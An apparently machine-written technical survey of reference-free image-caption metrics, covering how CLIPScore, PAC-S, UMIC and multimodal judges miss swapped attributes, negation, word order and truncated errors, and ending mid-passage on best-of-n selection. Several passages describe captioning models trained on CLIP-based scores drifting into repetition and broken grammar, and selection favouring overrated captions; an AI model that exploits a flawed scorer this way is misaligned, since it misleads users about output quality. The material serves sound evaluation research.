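# Robustness of automatic caption metrics to fluent but flawed outputs, and training on adversarial negatives

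## How a metric scores a caption without reference captions

Image captioning is the task of producing a short text that describes a picture. Human raters can judge whether a new captioning model writes better captions than an old one, but they are slow and cost money, so most comparisons rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that give each caption a score. A *reference-based metric* compares the caption with captions that people wrote earlier for the same picture. A *reference-free metric* needs only the picture and the caption. Reference-free metrics became practical around 2021, and they work on any picture, including the great majority that nobody has captioned.

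Metrics that score captions without references agree fairly well with human raters on average, but they also give high scores to some captions that a careful reader would mark down for wrong content, broken grammar or repetition. Such a *flawed caption* has a limited effect on an average over thousands of ordinary ones. It does more harm when somebody picks captions by their score or trains a model to raise the score, because both favor overrated captions.

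### Why captioning moved away from references

BLEU, one of the oldest metrics still in use, came from machine translation. It counts how many of the caption's word sequences (single words, pairs, triples and so on) also occur in the reference captions, and it penalises captions that are too short. CIDEr, which was made for captioning, gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the dataset, so "frisbee" counts for more than "a". *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) lists the usual complaints about both metrics: they ignore the image, they often correlate weakly with human judgement, and they depend on the style and quality of the available references.

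Metrics that compare a caption with references can give it very different scores depending on the reference. *UMIC* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the picture shows one dog in the snow with a stick in its mouth, and the caption is "A dog standing on the snow with a dog". CIDEr scores this caption 3.166 against a reference that also has a dog standing in the snow, but 0.281 against another correct reference, about a little dog holding sticks. Human raters gave the caption 1.875 out of 5. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) describes a general pattern in which word matching lowers the scores of good captions that use new words and raises the score of any caption with familiar ones.

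### How researchers measure agreement with human raters

The standard test of a metric is *rank correlation*, which measures how far the metric and the raters put captions in the same order. Captioning papers use Kendall's tau. Take every pair of captions, and let C be the number of pairs that the metric and the raters order alike and D the number that they order oppositely. With no ties,

tau = (C − D) / (C + D).

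Kendall's tau is 1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated orderings and −1 for reversed orderings. Real ratings contain many ties, which the variants tau-b and tau-c correct for in different ways. Papers usually report tau multiplied by 100.

On Flickr8k-Expert, a benchmark where people graded captions of 5,664 images from 1 to 4, Hessel and colleagues measured each metric's rank correlation with the human grades, multiplied by 100. A common version of BLEU scored 30.8, CIDEr 43.9 and their own reference-free metric, CLIPScore, 51.2. If there were no ties, 51.2 would mean that CLIPScore and the human graders ordered about 76 in 100 pairs of captions the same way. That level of agreement is useful for comparing systems over a whole dataset but rather poor for deciding between two particular captions.

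*Ranking accuracy* is a simpler measure. Raters choose the better of two captions for the same picture, and the accuracy is the share of pairs in which the metric scores their choice higher. Guessing would give 50%. Pascal-50S has 4,000 such pairs, with 48 judgements each. CLIPScore reached 99.3% when people wrote both captions and one was wrong, 70.4% when two captioning models wrote them, and 56.5% when people wrote both and both were correct.

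Both measures test a metric only as thoroughly as the benchmark's captions allow, and Lee and colleagues found a problem with those in Flickr8k. Many were written for other pictures, and most of the ratings are near the bottom of the scale, so a metric can do well by separating related captions from unrelated ones. It could also ignore grammar completely and score almost as well, because people wrote all the captions. When the same researchers collected ratings for the output of four more recent captioning models, CIDEr's tau fell from 41.9 on Flickr8k to 30.7, and that of their own metric fell from 46.8 to 32.8.

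### Two separate encoders: CLIPScore and PAC-S

CLIPScore uses CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two neural networks called encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so a program can compare them, usually by taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

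The encoders learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the web, by *contrastive training*: training that raises the score of matching pairs relative to mismatched ones. Each step takes a batch of N pairs and computes all N × N cosines. Write s(i, j) for the cosine between image i and text j, and T for a "temperature" that sets how sharply differences count. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/T) ],

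where the sum runs over all the texts in the batch. A matching loss runs the other way, from each text to all the images. To lower the loss, training has to push up the cosine of the true pair and push down the cosines of the N − 1 wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768.

Hessel and colleagues took the finished model and changed none of its weights. They put the words "A photo depicts" in front of the caption, computed the two embeddings and defined

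CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0).

The observed cosines were never negative, so taking the max with 0 has no effect in practice. They ranged from roughly 0 to 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1.

Suppose a picture shows a girl in a yellow coat feeding a white horse. In this invented example, the caption "A girl in a yellow coat feeds a white horse" has a cosine of 0.30 with the picture, and "A girl in a white coat feeds a yellow horse" has a cosine of 0.31. The scores are 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.750 and 2.5 × 0.31 = 0.775, so the false caption scores higher. Changing the factor of 2.5 to any other positive number would not change the order. The gap of 0.01 between the cosines is also significant in CLIP's training, which multiplies cosines by up to 100 before taking the exponential. At a multiplier of 100, that gap gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the false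 caption.

The method works surprisingly well on everyday photographs. To rule out memorised web images, the CLIPScore team tested it on 250 personal photographs that had never been online, each with two machine-written captions. The metric matched the majority human choice 86% of the time, while human agreement was 93%. Comparing captions with references still worked much better on news photographs, where METEOR, another word-matching metric, matched 93% of human choices and CLIPScore matched 65%. A good news caption may include facts that the picture can't confirm, such as the name of a house tour's organiser.

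PAC-S keeps CLIPScore's formula, with a scaling factor of 2 instead of 2.5, but changes the embeddings. In *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation*, Sarto, Barraco and colleagues (2023) argued that text from the web is a poor model of what a caption should be. They retrained only CLIP's final projections, the last step before the comparison, on COCO, a collection of more than 120,000 images with five human captions each. To get more correct pairs, they used an image generator to make a picture for each caption and a captioning model to write a caption for each picture. Tau on Flickr8k-Expert rose from 51.2 to 54.3. The wrong pairs in training were still only mismatched images and captions from the same batch.

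In *MSD-Score*, Kan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare whole distributions of image-patch and word embeddings. They argue that a single overall similarity score often fails to detect invented objects, missing attributes and wrong relations.

### One joint encoder with a scoring layer: UMIC

In CLIP each encoder finishes its summary before the two summaries meet. A joint encoder takes the picture and the caption together, so that the word "yellow" can interact with the coat and with the horse before anything gets compressed into one vector. UMIC, the metric of Lee and colleagues, builds on UNITER, a joint encoder that had already learned from many image-text pairs to predict whether a text belongs to an image. Its input is a list of image regions followed by the words of the caption. Its output includes one vector h that represents the combination, and a single added layer turns h into a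 score:

S = sigmoid(W·h + b).

W and b are learned numbers, and the sigmoid function maps any value to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers then fine-tuned the network to score human captions above damaged versions of them.

For a picture of two giraffes, the network gave the caption "three giraffes standing in a field of grass" 0.770 before fine-tuning and 0.352 after it, which is closer to the human score of 0.200. The component that finds the image regions can still miss objects. In another picture it missed a baseball bat, and UMIC gave a caption about a man swinging a bat 0.094, while people had rated the caption 0.450.

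Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) return to this design in *BEiTScore* with a newer joint encoder, starting from a version already trained to answer questions about pictures.

### Multimodal judges: FLEUR, EXPERT and VQAScore

A *multimodal judge* is a large model that is given an image and a caption and asked for a score or a verdict. *FLEUR* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2024) prompts LLaVA, an open model, to rate the caption from 0.0 to 1.0. The prompt describes only the ends of the scale. A caption at 0.0 "does not describe the image at all", and one at 1.0 describes it accurately and clearly.

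Left alone, LLaVA returns a few favourite numbers again and again, which produces ties. FLEUR therefore uses the probabilities behind the digits. Let p(k) be the probability that the first decimal is k, and q(k) the same for the second decimal. Then

FLEUR = 0.1 × Σ k·p(k) + 0.01 × Σ k·q(k).

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to 8 and 0.3 to 7 for the first decimal digit, then 0.6 to 5 and 0.4 to 0 for the second, the printed answer would be 0.85. The smoothed score is 0.1 × 7.7 + 0.01 × 3.0 = 0.80. Another caption with the same printed answer but different probabilities would get a different smoothed score.

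*EXPERT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) keeps the smoothing but also fine-tunes a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA on human ratings and some 42,000 written explanations, organised by fluency, relevance and descriptiveness. The model produces the score before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced the score.

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) introduced VQAScore in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* to measure how well generated images match their prompts, but the same calculation can score captions. It inserts the caption into the question "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that a visual question answering model, given the image, answers "Yes".

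The table gives figures from Gomes and colleagues, who compared most of these metrics on the same benchmarks. Their CLIPScore figure differs slightly from the one originally reported. GFLOPs are billions of arithmetic operations.

| Metric | Source of the score | Parameters (millions) | GFLOPs | Tau on Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | cosine of two embeddings | 151 | 7 | 52.3 |
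| PAC-S | the same, with retrained projections | 151 | 5 | 54.3 |
| BEiTScore (large) | joint encoder and scoring layer | 675 | 297 | 60.2 |
| VQAScore | probability of "Yes" | 11,460 | 3,742 | 41.0 |
| FLEUR | smoothed digits from a prompted model | 13,351 | 9,317 | 53.0 |
| EXPERT | smoothed digits after fine-tuning | 13,351 | 9,317 | 56.7 |

FLEUR uses more than a thousand times as much computation as CLIPScore but scores less than one point higher. EXPERT and BEiTScore do better, probably in large part because both were trained on human ratings. VQAScore scores below even CIDEr's 43.9, perhaps because a yes-or-no question is a poor match for raters who grade partial correctness on a four-point scale. The judges in the table all run on fairly old open models, so the figures are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would score in the same role.

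Some designs do not follow this scheme. For example, *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026) proposes rebuilding the image from the caption and testing whether the rebuilt image has the same meaning as the original.

### Three kinds of flaw

The girl and the horse can serve again, with one invented caption for each kind of flaw.

- **Fluent but false:** "A girl in a white coat feeds a yellow horse." The grammar is fine and every word fits something in the picture, but the colours have changed places. A wrong number or an object that is not there belongs here too.
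- **Right words in broken grammar:** "Girl yellow coat a feeding horse white the by." The words are accurate and the sentence is not a sentence.
- **Padding or repetition:** "A girl feeds a white horse with a horse and a horse in the horse area." It starts well and then adds words that carry no information.

These errors occur in practice. Lee and colleagues examined 100 of the lowest-rated captions in each of two datasets and found wrong keywords and ungrammatical sentences among the main errors. They also noticed repeated words and unfinished sentences. Their remaining category was captions unrelated to the picture, which reference-free metrics catch easily. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) and *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) both report that broken grammar and repetition become common once a captioning model trains on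 a CLIP-based score.

A language model used as the judge should handle grammar better, and to some extent it does. Kim and colleagues give the example of "A baby laying on a bed with a blue", which ends mid-phrase. People gave it 0.20. FLEUR gave it 0.585, with an explanation about the bed not being blue. EXPERT gave it 0.432 and pointed out the abrupt ending, but its explanation also called the caption mostly fluent. EXPERT's developers chose this single example to show their metric at an advantage, yet its score is still more than double the human one. Neither FLEUR's prompt nor VQAScore's question mentions grammar.

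### Why contrastive training leaves these gaps

CLIP's loss compares the picture of the girl and the horse with its own caption and the 32,767 other texts in the batch, nearly all of which describe something else, such as a pair of shoes or a football match. An encoder that detects "girl", "horse" and "yellow" will already score the right caption far above the others. The caption with the swapped colours is almost certainly not in the batch, so it does not appear in the sum, and nothing in training pushes its cosine down. A *negative* is a caption used in training as an example of what should score low for an image. A *hard negative* is one close enough to a correct caption that the metric tends to confuse the two. Random batches from the web contain very few hard negatives.

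The expected result is an encoder that treats a caption as a bag of words, largely ignoring their order. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, using a benchmark called ARO (attribution, relation and order). Its relation test has 23,937 images, each with a correct caption and a reversed one, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The attribution test has 28,748 cases in which two properties are swapped. The order tests compare a caption with four scrambled versions of it.

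CLIP picked the right caption in 62% of the attribution cases, 56% of the spatial relations and 61% of the verb relations, where chance is 50%. On the scrambled COCO captions it reached 46%. Chance there is 20%, so word order had some influence, but a scrambled version scored highest in more than half the cases. Other models of the time had similar trouble. BLIP, for example, assigned 81% probability to a caption in which the grass was eating the horse.

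A second experiment by Yuksekgonul and colleagues explains why nobody had noticed this weakness with word order. Such models were usually tested on retrieval, which means finding the right caption for an image among thousands. When the researchers shuffled the words of the captions and repeated the test, most models lost only a little accuracy. Contrastive training is in effect retrieval practice, so a model can do well at it without learning word order. Adding captions with swapped words to the training made the models much more sensitive to order, which supports this explanation.

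*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) revises part of this account by testing whether CLIP's embeddings lack the information about which property belongs to which object. Simple linear classifiers were trained to recover the colour of a named object from a single embedding, in scenes with two objects. On one synthetic dataset with eight colours, they were right 96% of the time from the image embedding and 100% from the text embedding. But when CLIP matched images to text on the same dataset, it chose the right caption over the swapped one only 56% of the time. The information is therefore present in both embeddings but lost when CLIP compares them. A linear adjustment to the text embeddings recovered part of it, which suggests that a repair is possible, but CLIPScore in its current form still has the problem because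 it relies entirely on that comparison.

CLIP's score does not directly penalise ungrammatical captions, because CLIP is not trained to predict the next word. A language model is, so it gives low probability to "horse and a horse in the horse area". Gomes and colleagues note that repeating keywords can raise scores like CLIP's. When developing CLIP, Radford and colleagues first tried a model that predicted the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words occurred. Replacing prediction with the contrastive objective made learning another four times more efficient. They built the text encoder so that a language-modelling objective could be added later, but left that to future work.

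The last gap is that CLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens (words or pieces of words; the original paper gives 76), which *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) puts at three or four sentences. The limit doesn't matter for COCO captions, which average 13.5 tokens. But the detailed descriptions in DOCCI, a newer dataset, average 141.5, so close to half of a typical one is cut off, and errors or padding there cannot change the score. The usable length may be even shorter. In *Long-CLIP* (2024), retrieval accuracy grew only slowly once captions passed 20 tokens. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* also found that putting the uninformative sentence "This is a photo." before a description made retrieval worse, even though every informative word was still within the limit. An error late in a long caption therefore tends to lower the score less than the same error in the first sentence.

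## Testing a metric with pairs of captions that differ by one error

High agreement with human raters is weak evidence that a metric detects errors, because the usual rating benchmarks contain few captions that are nearly right. In Flickr8k, where many of the captions belong to other images, Lee and colleagues found that most ratings were below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Composite, another common benchmark, the ratings cluster near 0 and 1, which Lee and colleagues attribute to having only one rater per caption. They also found the captions crude because old models had written them.

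Such benchmarks can hide real differences between metrics. On Composite, UNITER (the joint encoder inside UMIC) had a tau of 55.4 before any training on damaged captions, and UMIC had 56.1 after it. The gap was about three points on a newer set of 1,000 captions that the same researchers collected, with five raters per caption. The metrics also ranked in a different order on that set than on the older benchmarks.

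A more direct test uses pairs. The tester takes an image with a correct caption, makes a wrong caption by changing as little as possible, and has the metric score both. A misranking is a pair in which the correct caption fails to get the higher score:

misranking rate = (pairs with S(image, correct) ≤ S(image, wrong)) / (all pairs).

Random scores would misrank 50% of pairs. Because the two captions in a pair share their topic and most of their words, a high misranking rate suggests that the metric does not reliably penalize the kind of error that separates them.

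### Pairs built from visual questions

Ahmadi and Agrawal (2024), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, ran this test on CLIPScore, UMIC and PAC-S. They took questions about photographs from VQAv2, a dataset with several human answers to each question, and had ALBEF, a model that answers questions about images, answer them too. Leaving out yes-or-no questions, they kept those where ALBEF's answer matched none of the human ones. GPT-J, a language model, then turned each question into a pair of sentences, one using the human answer and the other using ALBEF's. A typical sentence was "The color of the grass is brown."

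This method produces the sort of mistake that captioning models make. If a person in yellow trousers stands near a red car, a model may describe the trousers as red, which is a plausible colour for trousers and appears elsewhere in the picture. The two sentences in a pair are also very similar. Their average word overlap, as an F1 score where 1 means identical words, was 0.725, compared with 0.224 for correct and incorrect captions of the same image in Composite.

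CLIPScore misranked 46.34% of the 38,383 pairs, UMIC 45.99% and PAC-S 46.84%, all only slightly better than chance. Five people did the same task on each of 2,000 pairs, and their majority vote was wrong on 15.4% of them.

Some of the labels are wrong too. An expert checked 100 of ALBEF's answers that had been marked wrong and found that 10 were right. In a separate check of 2,000 generated sentences, a majority of the five workers judged 255 to be faulty, for reasons including broken grammar, missing information and invented details. Bad pairs push every misranking rate towards 50%, but they can't explain much of this result. Even if a third of the pairs were so flawed that CLIPScore misranked half of them by chance, it would still have misranked about 45% of the rest. The noise probably affects the human figure more, since people can't reliably pick the intended caption when both are correct.

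Ahmadi and Agrawal also compared average scores by type of question, using a larger set of 179,297 sentences. They rescaled each metric's scores to run from 0 to 1 within each experiment, so the scores are comparable only within a metric. For questions about which sport a picture showed, CLIPScore averaged 0.584 for right answers and 0.480 for wrong ones. Wrong answers scored slightly higher than right ones for "how many" questions (0.475 against 0.468) and much higher for "what time" questions (0.469 against 0.405). The right and wrong answers in this larger set belong to different questions and pictures, which may account for part of the difference. Still, the pattern fits the way CLIP was trained, since reading a clock rarely helps to tell a picture's caption from the others in a random batch.

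### Changing one property at a time

To find out which errors the metrics miss, Ahmadi and Agrawal built 23,841 sets of four sentences. In each set, one sentence gave the correct answer, and the other three gave a plausible wrong answer, the name of an object in the picture, and a random word. For a photograph with brown grass and a giraffe, the wrong sentences said that the color of the grass is "green, white", "giraffe" and "grill". CLIPScore gave the correct sentence 0.405 and the giraffe sentence 0.736. Averaged over all the sets, two of the three metrics also scored the sentence naming an object in the picture higher than the correct one.

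| Answer in the sentence | CLIPScore | PAC-S | UMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.501 | 0.576 | 0.487 |
| Plausible but wrong | 0.474 | 0.527 | 0.242 |
| Object in the picture | 0.526 | 0.601 | 0.354 |
| Random word | 0.458 | 0.522 | 0.275 |

On average, CLIPScore and PAC-S score a nonsensical sentence that names something visible in the image higher than a correct one. UMIC scores the correct sentence highest but, like the other two metrics, scores the nonsensical sentence well above one with a plausible mistake.

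Naming more objects also raises the score. For 19,412 images, Ahmadi and Agrawal wrote sentences of the form "There is a person, a sports ball and a baseball bat", naming one, two or three objects that were in the picture. CLIPScore rose from 0.449 to 0.512 to 0.561, and PAC-S from 0.500 to 0.540 to 0.578, while UMIC stayed near 0.2. They decline to call this good or bad, which is fair, since a caption with three correct objects tells the reader more than a caption with one. When they scrambled the words, however, a list of three objects still scored 0.540 under CLIPScore, higher than the 0.512 for the intact sentence with two, which is harder to defend.

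The size of an object in the image also affects the score. For each of 24,610 images, the researchers picked one object that takes up a large area and one that takes up a small area, and wrote a true sentence about each. On average, CLIPScore and PAC-S scored the sentences about large objects higher, while UMIC scored those about small objects higher. For one picture of a pizza and a smaller knife, CLIPScore gave the ungrammatical "A there pizza is" 0.664 and the correct "There is a knife" only 0.460.

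Two further tests return to counting misrankings:

- **Negation.** The researchers turned 80,530 yes-or-no questions into true sentences and then negated each answer, which makes the sentence false. CLIPScore misranked 41.36% of these pairs, UMIC 44.24% and PAC-S 41.83%.
- **Shuffled words.** They scrambled 214,354 correct sentences. CLIPScore misranked 34.32%, PAC-S 43.05% and UMIC only 9.18%.

UMIC probably did well on shuffled words because its training included captions with scrambled word order as examples that should score low. It had no comparable examples of negation, where it did slightly worse than the other two metrics. Its 45.99% on ordinary wrong answers also suggests that the benefit of training on one kind of error did not extend very far to others.

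### Audits on COCO photographs

Charles, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested CLIPScore and PAC-S on 5,000 COCO images in *A Diagnostic Framework for Auditing Reference-Free Vision-Language Metrics*. They report average scores, which measure how far a score moves but not how often the wrong caption scores higher. Shuffling the words of a human caption lowered CLIPScore by about 10% and PAC-S by about 3%. Converting the image to black and white, which leaves nearly all captions true, lowered them by 2.6% and 1.2%. Shuffling the words therefore lowered PAC-S only about three times as much as removing the colour from the image.

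Errors of position had almost no effect on the scores. The audit swapped left and right in sentences such as "There is a cycle left of a toothbrush". CLIPScore rose slightly when it should have fallen, from 0.2301 for the correct version to 0.2340 for the wrong one. PAC-S fell from 0.6670 to 0.6626. When the sentence placed a single object on one side of the picture, the scores for the correct and incorrect versions differed by less than 0.1% under both metrics.

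The audit also found that equally acceptable captions received different scores. True sentences about a single object scored highest when the object filled roughly 60 to 80% of the picture. Under CLIPScore, sentences about people scored 16.2% below the average across categories, and sentences about animals scored highest. Adding "African" to a plain sentence about an object such as a chair lowered CLIPScore by 5.5%, and "Arabian" lowered it by 4.9%, while "American" and "European" lowered it the least. Even if a metric can reasonably penalize any adjective the picture cannot confirm, the penalty should be about the same for every region. The audit's main limit is that most of these tests used one clear object and a fixed sentence pattern, which is far from what captioning models usually write.

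The opposite test changes the picture or the wording in a way that should not affect the score. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the 2025 audit, ran this test on CLIPScore, PAC-S, UMIC, FLEUR and a judge built on GPT-5. People compared 480 of the edited pairs with their originals and saw no difference in quality in 96.6% of cases. Yet moving the main object from the top left to the bottom right raised scores by about 7 to 9%, and flipping the picture upside down raised them by 6 to 8%. The GPT-5 judge's scores shifted in the same direction as those of the older metrics, but by less.

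Such shifts matter when two captioning systems have similar scores. Agarwal and colleagues took pairs of systems whose average scores differed by 0.7% and measured how often an edit would reverse their order on an image. Moving the object reversed the order in about 36% of cases for CLIPScore and in 23 to 27% for UMIC, FLEUR and the judge.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had run similar stress tests on text generation metrics in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. They took human-written translations, summaries and articles, added one type of error at a time, and failed any metric whose average score did not drop. They also increased the amount of each error step by step and expected the score to keep falling. Most metrics passed most tests, but several popular ones failed when the researchers cut off the end of a summary, and two failed when they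 switched the order of sentences. UniEval, which asks a language model yes-or-no questions about a summary, gave real summaries 0.864 on average but gave 0.905 to a text that said only that the answer was yes and the summary was coherent. BLEU passed every translation test, although newer metrics agree with human raters better, so a metric can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. The researchers also warn that a metric that passes all their tests may still have blind spots, because the tests cover only the errors that somebody thought of.

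### Passing the test without the picture

A metric can also pass a pair test for the wrong reason. If the wrong caption is odd in itself, the metric can reject it without using the image. For example, it can reject "The grass is eating the horse" because that would be false of almost any photograph.

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only programs on three benchmarks whose wrong captions had been made by rule, by replacing, swapping or shuffling words. The wrong captions included "Sheep is hardwood" and "Right has word another word." One program, Vera, estimates whether a statement is plausible, and the other checks grammar. By choosing the caption with the higher score, without seeing the images, these programs beat the best of 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 benchmark tasks.

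Hsieh and colleagues replaced the incorrect captions in three stages. In the first, ChatGPT rewrote captions from COCO and was told to keep them fluent and sensible. For "Two adult bears play fight in the water", the old rules had produced a caption about bears fighting in the soda, while ChatGPT produced one about a flock of ducks fighting in the water. In the second stage, people removed rewrites that still described the image correctly. If the child on the sofa is a girl, for example, replacing "child" with "girl" leaves the caption correct.

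The third stage removed the remaining clues statistically. For each pair, the researchers computed two gaps,

g₁ = Vera(correct) − Vera(wrong) and g₂ = Grammar(correct) − Grammar(wrong),

and placed the pair on a plane with g₁ and g₂ as coordinates. They divided the plane into a grid and matched each cell with the cell directly opposite across the origin. Wherever one cell held more pairs than its opposite, they dropped pairs at random until the two were equal. After that, for every pair in which the correct caption looks more plausible by some amount, there is another in which the wrong caption does by about the same amount. Choosing the more plausible caption then works half the time.

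The result, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 pairs in which the wrong caption has an object, property or relation replaced, or an object or property swapped or added. Vera and the grammar checker both fell to about 50%, while people scored between 97 and 100% on every type of error. The 17 CLIP models did well when one object replaced another, but none reached 75% when two objects or two properties were swapped.

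Attempts to repair CLIP also looked less effective on the rebuilt test, SugarCrepe. One attempt trained CLIP on captions with replaced words as negatives. On wrong captions made by the old rules, this training raised accuracy for replaced words from 77% with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.5%, about the human level. On SugarCrepe, it raised accuracy only from 84.8% to 88.3%. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly learned to recognise the traces that the old rules leave in a sentence.

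SugarCrepe also leaks. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a captioning model and tested it without the pictures, selecting whichever caption the model gave a higher probability. It scored 82.4% on SugarCrepe, while CLIP scored 72.9%. The balancing had removed only the clues that two particular programs could detect. The grammar checker used for the filtering scored 52.7%, but two closely related checkers scored 67.8% and 68.5%. In pairs where the wrong caption adds something, its extra length is also a clue. A language model assigns a lower total probability to a longer text, and this alone picked the right caption in more than 90% of those pairs.

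A more basic problem is that people wrote the correct captions and a machine generated the wrong ones. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking both from the same source and testing with several images and captions at once. Ahmadi and Agrawal's pairs partly follow the first recommendation, since GPT-J generated both sentences from the same question.

### How the metrics compared in 2026

Gomes and colleagues, who developed BEiTScore, ran most current metrics on five such tests. In nocaps-FOIL, the wrong caption replaces one object with a related one, such as "bus" for "car". VALSE covers counting, actions, plurals and spatial relations, among other things. Winoground has 400 hand-made examples, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A metric passes an example only if it matches both captions and both images correctly. The long-caption test puts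 the error far into a detailed description. Each number in the table is the percentage that the metric got right.

| Metric | nocaps-FOIL | SugarCrepe | VALSE | Winoground | Long captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 87.5 | 77.1 | 64.2 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| PAC-S | 91.8 | 77.2 | 69.1 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| CLIPScore with Long-CLIP | 95.0 | 79.0 | 69.1 | 7.3 | 66.7 |
| BEiTScore (large) | 98.2 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 34.5 | 90.7 |
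| FLEUR | 97.2 | 88.0 | 87.7 | 28.8 | 82.4 |
| EXPERT | 98.5 | 89.7 | 85.2 | 28.3 | 94.3 |
| VQAScore | 95.2 | 92.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 92.9 | 66.7 | 71.4 | – | 80.8 |
| People | – | 98.9 | – | 85.5 | – |
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 50 | 16.7 | 50 |

The metrics that process image and text together score well above those that compare two separate embeddings, and the gap is smallest when the error is a single wrong object. Some of the lead on SugarCrepe may come from the text alone, since the judges contain language models and a text-only model reached 82.4% there. VALSE is better evidence of the lead because the best text-only model that Udandarao and colleagues tried reached only about 65% on it.

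VQAScore agreed least with raters among the metrics compared in the previous section, but it ranks first on both SugarCrepe and Winoground. Its score, the probability of a "Yes" answer, seems well suited to deciding which of two captions is true.

CLIPScore and PAC-S do worse than random guessing on Winoground. Unlike random scores, CLIPScore's scores are not independent of each other. Two captions with the same words have nearly the same embedding, so the image closer to one caption is usually closer to the other too. The metric then assigns both captions to the same image and fails. This would explain why CLIPScore picked the right image for both captions in only 11.3% of examples, where chance is 25%, while it picked the right caption for both images in 35.5%.

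GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024, and its figures are weak evidence about today's strongest models. They may not measure GPT-4o well either, because a judge that replies with a round number will often give both captions the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. FLEUR and EXPERT mostly avoid ties by using the probabilities the model assigns to the digits of the score.

BEiTScore's own results should be treated with some caution because its developers ran the comparison, built the long-caption test, and trained the metric on wrong captions similar to those it was tested on. These concerns give no reason to doubt how the older metrics rank against each other.

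A metric can be highly accurate on pairs even if its scores aren't comparable across pictures. Gomes and colleagues also report AUC, the chance that a random correct caption outscores a random wrong one, which may belong to a different picture. CLIPScore falls from 87.5% on pairs to an AUC of 73.7 on nocaps-FOIL, and EXPERT falls from 94.3% on pairs to an AUC of 70.3 on long captions. AUC is the more relevant measure for discarding every caption below a certain score, because a cut-off compares captions across pictures.

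### Errors that the encoder never receives

CLIPScore has 0.0% accuracy on long captions because it gives the correct and the wrong caption equal scores, and accuracy counts only the pairs in which the correct caption scores strictly higher. Gomes and colleagues had GPT-4o change a role, an action, a number, a property or a position in detailed descriptions, always after the 77th token. CLIP's text encoder cuts the text off at that point, so it produces identical embeddings for the two captions.

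The AUC for the same test is exactly 50.0, which fits this explanation. With one correct and one wrong caption drawn at random,

AUC = P(correct scores higher) + ½ · P(the scores are equal),

so ties count as half and a metric with no information gets 50. Breaking each tie with a coin flip would have lifted CLIPScore's accuracy from 0 to about 50% without making the metric any better. The comparison also included short captions with errors about text visible in the picture, such as the wording of a sign. Those fit within the limit, and CLIPScore got 81.7% of them right.

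Raising the token limit only partly solves the problem. With Long-CLIP, which accepts 248 tokens, CLIPScore reaches 66.7% on the late errors, with an AUC of 54.5. Lavoie and colleagues suggest that because long descriptions usually open with a summary of the picture, a model trained on them can learn to rely on that first sentence. The attention Long-CLIP's encoder gives each word peaks at the start and declines steadily after about the tenth position. Swapping the first and fourth sentences of a description lowered retrieval accuracy by 9.7%, and removing the first sentence lowered it by 17.1%.

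Truncation is still a problem. *Clipstral* (2026) lists several recent models with separate encoders, including SigLIP2 and PE-Core, that cut off text beyond a fixed length. Captions have also grown longer, partly because machines now write many of them. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) examined one collection of long machine-written captions in which practically every caption exceeded CLIP's limit of 77 tokens, and between 22 and 40% exceeded even Long-CLIP's limit. Counting tied scores is an easy way to detect truncation before relying on a metric, because two different captions with exactly the same score have probably lost the part in which they differ.

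## Selecting the outputs a metric likes best

A researcher can look for errors that no pair test covers by having a captioning model write many captions for one picture, then comparing the caption that the metric scores highest with the picture. This is called *best-of-n selection*, where n is the number of captions. It requires no training and no prepared wrong captions. Researchers usually use it to get better output, and it often works. It also exposes the metric's errors, because the highest-scoring caption may be overrated rather than good.

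### How much of the winner's lead is error

Write score = quality + error, where quality is what a careful reader would give the caption and error is whatever the metric adds or takes away. Suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed across candidates, each with mean 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case reduces to

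average quality at score s = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so on average half of the winner's lead over a typical candidate is error. The lead also grows with n, though slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the classical result that the largest of n standard normal draws averages at most √(2 log n), and comes close to that for large n. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the winner looks like this on average:

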